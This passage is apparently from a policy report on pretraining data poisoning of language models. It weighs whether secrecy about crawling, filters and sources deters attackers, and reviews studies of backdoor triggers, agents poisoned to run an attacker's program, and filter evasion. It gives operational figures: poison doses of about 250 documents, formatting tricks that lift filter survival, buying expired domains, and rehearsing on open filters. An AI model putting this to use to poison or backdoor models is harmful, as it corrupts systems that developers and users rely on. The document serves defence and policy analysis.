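The sources other than crawling could also be entry points. Of these, user data lets an attacker target a company most precisely, because a conversation with Claude goes to Anthropic and not to OpenAI. Anyone can type a false claim into a chat and agree to let the company train on it, but the company can see which account it came from. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses how many conversations it uses or how it filters them. Physical texts are a much slower route, since an attacker would have to get something printed and hope that Anthropic acquired it.

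Synthetic data could carry poison from one model to the next. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with three earlier models. If one of them had been trained on a planted opinion, that opinion might have appeared in the data it generated. An odd trigger phrase would probably not spread this way, because a model is unlikely to produce one unprompted. This is a guess by analogy with the HalfLife rewriting test.

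### The dispute over detail

The Commission says it limits disclosure to protect trade secrets. How a developer finds, selects and mixes its data affects how good its model is, and a competitor could copy those methods if they were disclosed in full. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. It doesn't mention poisoning as a reason for withholding anything.

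Campaigners had asked for much more disclosure. Open Future (2024), a European digital-policy organisation, proposed that developers disclose how they chose their crawlers' starting pages and which links to follow, and publish a list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains, weighted by how much each contributed. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* supported the approach, arguing that the law calls for "due consideration" of trade secrets but not absolute deference. When the final form came out, Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had weakened much of the substance and replaced exact sizes with broad ranges.

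Maynard also cites a coalition of 38 creators' and rights holders' organisations who say the rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights. A novelist can learn from Anthropic's summary that the company trained on physical texts, but not whether her own work was among them. Researchers similarly complain that they don't know which Common Crawl archives a developer used. If they did, they could search those archives for propaganda or poison.

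These complaints are about both the form and how companies complete it. Companies that leave out the domain lists aren't following the form, but the Commission never asked for a recipe.

### Which details would help an attacker

A developer could still object to fuller disclosure on security grounds, and for some details the objection would be reasonable. The starting pages and link rules that Open Future wanted published would show an attacker where to seek links. Common Crawl publishes this information, but OpenAI doesn't.

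An exact schedule of future crawler visits would help an attacker who can keep text in place only briefly, like the vandal in the Wikipedia study. The form requires only the months of the crawl, and the company publishes them after the crawl is over.

Someone who writes whole pages could use the full filter rules to check in advance whether a page was likely to pass. The rules would help much less with comments on other people's pages, because rewriting comments hardly changed their survival in the HalfLife study.

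The names of the largest domains are of almost no use to an attacker. Everyone already assumes that developers train on Wikipedia, and confirming it doesn't make Wikipedia easier to edit unnoticed. Naming small sources is riskier. If a developer relied on one specialist forum for its knowledge of sewing machines, an attacker who knew this could post there and ignore the rest of the web. Lists of sources can also leak accidentally. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet from a contractor, Surge AI, listing the sites that workers should use or avoid when helping to fine-tune Claude. The spreadsheet was in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open.

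The top-10% list falls between these extremes, because a list of three million names would include many obscure sites. Some of their domains would have expired by the time the list came out. An attacker could buy one and wait for the crawler to return, much as Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that were listed in image datasets.

An attacker who found his site on the list would also learn that some of its text had got through the filters, because a company has to list a domain only if it used the domain's content in training. He couldn't learn this from server logs. He still wouldn't know which pages had got through, and a small site might not be listed at all. Defenders could search the same list for the Pravda network's sites to find out whether a developer had trained on them. DFRLab had to look for indirect evidence of this by testing what a model could recite.

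Naming the Common Crawl archives used to train a model would help defenders more than attackers. An attacker can't add a page to an archive after its release, and he can already check whether it includes his page. He would learn only whether that page could have been in the training data. Researchers could search the whole archive, including pages they had no reason to suspect before.

The European Commission also recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular domain that isn't on the list. This is voluntary, and none of the three summaries in the table includes such an offer. An attacker owns the copyright in whatever he writes, so he could ask about his own site and learn whether a company had trained on it, even if the site was too small to appear on the list.

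A company could instead give the full list to the AI Office or an outside auditor in confidence. Either could search it for known propaganda sites without telling the sites' owners which ones were on it. This would not help the novelist, or a publisher who wants to know whether its own site is on the list.

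## Whether secrecy works as a defence

A developer that publishes little about its crawling and filtering forces an attacker to guess how they work. Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of protection. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

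He reasoned that an enemy will probably learn a system's design sooner or later, because many people have to know how it works and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is easier to protect, since few people need to know it and they can change it in minutes.

Most of what AI developers hide about their data is part of the system's design, such as filtering rules, preferred sites and crawling habits. These can stay the same for months or years, and many employees and contractors know them. The shuffled copying order that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia snapshots is more like a cryptographic key, because only the order itself has to stay secret. Wikimedia could announce the shuffling, draw a new order every month and still protect about 90% of articles, by their estimate.

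Under Kerckhoffs's principle, hiding a design can be useful, but defenders shouldn't depend on it. A codebreaker can try a guess on an intercepted message and see at once whether it produces readable text, while a poisoner may have to wait a year for the next model to find out whether a guess was right. A secret that would be useless in a cipher could therefore still help against poisoning, depending on what it hides.

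### The size of the training set

Until recently, researchers mostly measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* let the attacker control 0.1% of the data and found that three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after the model had been turned into a chatbot. The simplest attack, which made the model answer a trigger with gibberish, lasted even at 0.001%. If an attack's success depends on the percentage, an attacker needs to know the size of the training set to decide how much to plant, and the largest models are the hardest to poison.

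But every model in that study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed number of documents, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

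Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a made-up trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

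The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. The table shows how the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data diverge for larger training sets.

| Size of training set | Poison needed at 0.001% of tokens | Poison needed at 250 documents |
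|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| 10 trillion tokens | 100 million tokens | 420,000 tokens |

The last row goes almost 40 times beyond the largest training set in the experiment, and nobody has published a test at that size.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that shapes a model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German trigger from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples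 or 100,000. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution in pretraining, but that can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the model stayed the same size.

The study did not test whether poison can get past a crawler or a filter, because the researchers put it directly into the training data. It tested simple behaviours, its largest model was small by 2026 standards, and the main experiments stopped before the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which took part in the study, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

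For at least one harmful behaviour, 250 documents were not enough. Hu and colleagues taught agents to download and run an attacker's program, and also tried smaller doses than the 0.1% in their main experiment. In five runs with 250 documents, no finished agent ever issued the command. Their documents were shorter than Souly and colleagues', at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them totalled only about 50,000 tokens. But even 2,500 of them, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each. These were single runs, and results in the main experiment had varied a lot from run to run, so they don't establish how many documents such an attack would need.

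Size also matters to an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on clean and partly corrupted data and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Suppose an attacker's text stays the same while the training set grows tenfold, so that ε falls to a tenth. If a were 1, the damage would also fall to a tenth. If a were 2, which is what the researchers' mathematics predicts for a smoothly behaving model, it would fall to a hundredth. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

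A large training set protects a model against general damage, and probably against planted opinions, even if its size is public. An attacker who has to plant 100 million tokens still has to plant them after the developer publishes the total. EU law already makes developers disclose the size within broad bands, which gives attackers little they could use.

### The schedule and the training recipe

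A secret crawling schedule hinders a vandal on Wikipedia but not the owner of a site, who can simply leave a page up.

The attacker also doesn't know when in training the page will be used, but this may not matter much. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, all three learned the trigger after about four batches. A long period of clean training then slowly weakened the effect, so the effect of poison used early may fade somewhat before training ends.

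Hiding the later stages of training gives little protection either. Chatbot developers format conversations with markers for who is speaking, and an attacker may not know which markers a developer uses. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, the poison imitated the formats of five other models and never the target's own, yet most of the attacks lasted. When Hu and colleagues used 32 wrong formats, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, but documents in ordinary prose, which don't depend on a chat format, succeeded on 92.7%.

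### The filters

Knowing a filter's rules can greatly help an attacker. In one test for *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a trivial formatting change raised the share of nonsense pages that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. To get 250 such pages through, an attacker would have needed about 1,500 without the change and about 270 with it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that restyling documents would reverse one open quality filter's decision on about 7% of them, letting in text it would otherwise have rejected.

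Knowing a filter's rules helps attackers less when they plant text in comments on other people's pages, and they don't need to know the rules if the filter already lets nearly everything through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined program code from Poison Fountain, a feed of documents with planted errors. About two thirds of the samples contained made-up facts, misused software functions or broken logic, but 93.6% of the samples passed an openly published code filter, compared with 95.0% of real code. Most of the samples passed because the filter checks the form of the code, and theirs was acceptable.

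An attacker who can't see a company's filters can practise on open ones, as Graf and colleagues assume in their description of the attacker. Whether this works depends on how closely the open filters resemble the company's.

There is some reason to expect private filters to resemble public ones. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter for educational pages, trained on a language model's ratings of sample pages. Meta and Microsoft had used the same technique on the unpublished training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3. FineWeb's developers reproduced it publicly to create FineWeb-Edu, one of the datasets on which anyone can now practise poisoning.

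But two filters built for similar purposes can select mostly different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's filter with DCLM's on a Common Crawl archive from 2021. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one filter rated as high quality, both gave that rating to only 10.1%.

| Rated as high quality by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
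| DCLM's filter only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

Practising on a different filter from the one a developer uses still gives an attacker some advantage. FineWeb-Edu's filter chose 5.17 million documents, and DCLM's filter also chose 1.15 million of those, or 22%. In a wider comparison, DCLM's filter rated about 11% of all text as high quality. A page that passed the first filter was roughly twice as likely as an average page to pass the second, but nearly four in five such pages still failed.

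The choice of text-extraction program adds more uncertainty, and it can affect whole sites. Li and colleagues found that for 7.6% of the web domains they examined, at least 80% of the surviving pages came from just one of three extraction programs. An attacker who put all their poisoned pages on such a site and tested them with the wrong program could misjudge how many would survive. But all three programs are free, so an attacker can run them all and use only the pages that survive under each.

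Some developers make the attacker's guess easier by combining filters and keeping any page that at least one of them accepts. *Nemotron-CC* did this to collect more good text. Its three filters each rated between 9% and 14% of the text as high quality, and together they accepted 25%. This approach gives a page prepared for a single open filter a better chance of being accepted.

### What an unknown survival rate costs

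The effect of hidden filters comes down to a short formula. If a fraction q of planted pages survives, and the attack needs K surviving documents, the attacker has to plant

N = K/q

pages. Graf and colleagues use the same sum to estimate the cost of planting comments.

The table sets K at 250 and assumes that each planted page has a one in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody to the campaign. The chance that nobody notices a campaign of N planted pages is therefore 0.9999^N. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, but it shows how the risk of detection grows with the number of pages.

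| Share surviving (q) | Pages to plant (N) | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,250 | 88% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.06% | about 417,000 | practically zero |

The second row is close to the HalfLife estimate for comments. The last row also assumes that the developer rephrases every page. In the HalfLife test, rephrasing left only 1.2% of gibberish triggers intact.

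An attacker who knew that q was 20% could plant 1,250 pages and would probably escape notice. One who knew only that q was between 0.5% and 20% would have to plan for the lower figure and plant 50,000, which would almost certainly attract attention. If q turned out to be 20%, 10,000 pages would reach the training set instead of 250, giving the developer 40 times as many chances to find one. The hidden filter makes the attack more expensive and more conspicuous, but an attacker with enough money and patience can still carry it out.

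The formula treats each page as a separate draw, so it understates how often a real campaign's pages are all kept or all removed. If all the pages are on one site, a single blocklist entry removes them all.

Only the last row, rephrasing, comes close to a real barrier, and it depends little on secrecy. It would remove nearly as many triggers if the developer announced it. An attacker who read the announcement might switch to planting opinions, which survive rephrasing much better, but still couldn't use most triggers.

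### The sources

A developer's choice of sources is another unknown, because q also depends on whether the crawler collects a page. If the crawler visits only one in ten of the sites an attacker uses, the attacker needs ten times as many pages.

Attackers can plan in advance when a model's data sources are public. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* estimates how much of an early Olmo model's open training data an attacker could poison through Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives a little under 0.3% of the training set, well above the 0.1% used in the paper's experiments, though an attacker would have to vandalise the whole encyclopedia to reach it. An attacker can't make even this rough estimate for a company that doesn't disclose how much of its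 training text comes from Wikipedia.

An attacker who spreads text widely has less need to know which pages a developer will use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. It estimates that an attacker without this knowledge could get planted comments into about twice that share of Common Crawl's documents.

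Secrecy about sources works best for a developer that relies on a few small sites for a particular subject. But if someone leaks the list of sites, the developer can't easily replace a good specialist forum.

### Attacking without a rehearsal

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) points out that many studies assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Such an attacker can train a copy of the model, see whether the poison works and adjust it. If a company keeps its pipeline private, the attacker can't fully test the poison before carrying out the attack.

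A hidden filter can be useful because a small shortfall in poisoned documents can make an attack fail. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 documents did nothing and 250 worked every time. An attacker who got only 150 through the filter might fail, and wouldn't find out until a new model was released. Even then, the attacker couldn't tell whether the crawler had missed the pages, a filter had dropped them, or later training had erased what the model learned.

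A well-funded attacker can test part of the attack in advance. Hu and colleagues trained their largest model in four and a half days on 16 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which a company or a government could rent. An attacker who trained a similar model could learn how much poison a given behaviour takes, at least at that size, but not how many of their pages would get into GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic argued that publishing the 250-document result would help defenders more than attackers, because the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their text into the training data. It noted that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. Anthropic keeps its own filters private, so it has some interest in this view, but the argument is sound for an attacker with one chosen target. It is weaker for an attacker willing to poison any model, who can practise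 on an open pipeline, attack the developers that use it or a similar one, and ignore the rest.

### What secrecy costs

The same secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 564 different documents from crawler traps and a poisoning service in Common Crawl, and one trap page in FineWeb. Both collections are public, so the researchers didn't need permission to search them. If the same pages are in OpenAI's or Google's data, only those companies can find them.

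Secrecy weakens one of the defender's main advantages. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Any researcher can search an open dataset for as long as copies exist, but only the employees a company assigns can inspect a closed one.

Openness also helps attackers. The trap's owner could have used the same search that found the trap page in FineWeb to learn that the page had survived. With a private dataset, an attacker would wait months to find this out, or never find out. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on how many people search the data, since it helps only attackers if nobody else looks.

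Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a company's statements about its filters. OpenAI and Anthropic say they filter their data, but outsiders can't tell whether a filter removes 99% of planted pages or 9%, so customers have to rely on the company's claims about how exposed a model is. The company may not know either, because measuring q requires a deliberate test in which its staff track marked pages through the pipeline. No large developer has published such a test.

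Finally, secrecy does not hide a pipeline from the people who run it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker might infiltrate those contractors. Such an insider would know the format, the filters and the schedule, and outsiders could not check the insider's work.

### Defences that an attacker may know about

A developer can apply Kerckhoffs's test to each defence by asking what would be left of it after publication.

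| Defence | What the developer could publish | What stays secret and can change |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing | That the times are random | The next set of times |
| Repeated fetches | That it fetches some pages twice | Which pages, and from which addresses |
| Provenance records | The whole method | Nothing |
| Tests with harmless backdoors | The method and the results | The triggers now in use |
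| Checks on an agent's actions | The main rules | Nothing essential |

**Random timing** works only where somebody will soon correct the text, as on Wikipedia or a well-moderated forum.

Repeated fetches from unlisted addresses can catch selective serving, and they might even work better if the developer announced them. An attacker who expects a second visit has to either risk discovery or show everyone the same poisoned page, which readers and Common Crawl can then see too.

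**Provenance records** show where each document came from, when a crawler fetched it and which models trained on it. They don't show whether a document is poisoned, but once someone exposes a hostile network, the developer can use them to find every page that came from it, drop those pages from the next training set and test the models already trained on them. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent's security should include the origin of its training data, and mention preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous text. That would also give less weight to legitimate but unknown writers, such as a retired mechanic.

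Filtering alone is a weak defence when an attack needs only a small number of documents. Suppose 2,500 poisoned documents reach a filter designed to recognise them. If it catches 90%, 250 remain, which is enough for the simple gibberish attack to work. To leave only 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests, the filter would have to catch 96%. If the attacker planted ten times as many documents, it would have to catch 99.6%.

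**Testing the finished model** doesn't depend on how the poison got in. But a backdoor is hard to detect because the model, like Hu and colleagues' agents, behaves normally until the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues list several ways to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger: flagging odd strings in a user's input, trying to reconstruct likely triggers, and comparing the model's internal workings with those of clean models. Each method has weaknesses. For example, odd strings are common in innocent text.

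Further training can remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that had the German trigger on German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably, and in Pythia the same kind of training almost eliminated it. But they chose those examples because they knew what the backdoor did. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which examples to use, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of ordinary training that weren't aimed at it.

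*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* recommends that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, in different amounts, and check which remain at the end. A developer might teach a model to name a particular flower whenever it reads a nonsense word, using 100 documents for one word and 1,000 for another. This would let the developer measure its own value of K at full scale, which nobody outside can do. The developer could publish the results and choose new words for the next model.

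**Checks on an agent's actions** come last. Whatever trigger an attacker has planted, an agent can do this kind of damage only by issuing a command. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. An attacker who has read those rules still has to find a harmful command that they permit. These checks can't help with a chatbot that has learned to prefer one carmaker to another, because the harm is in its ordinary answers.
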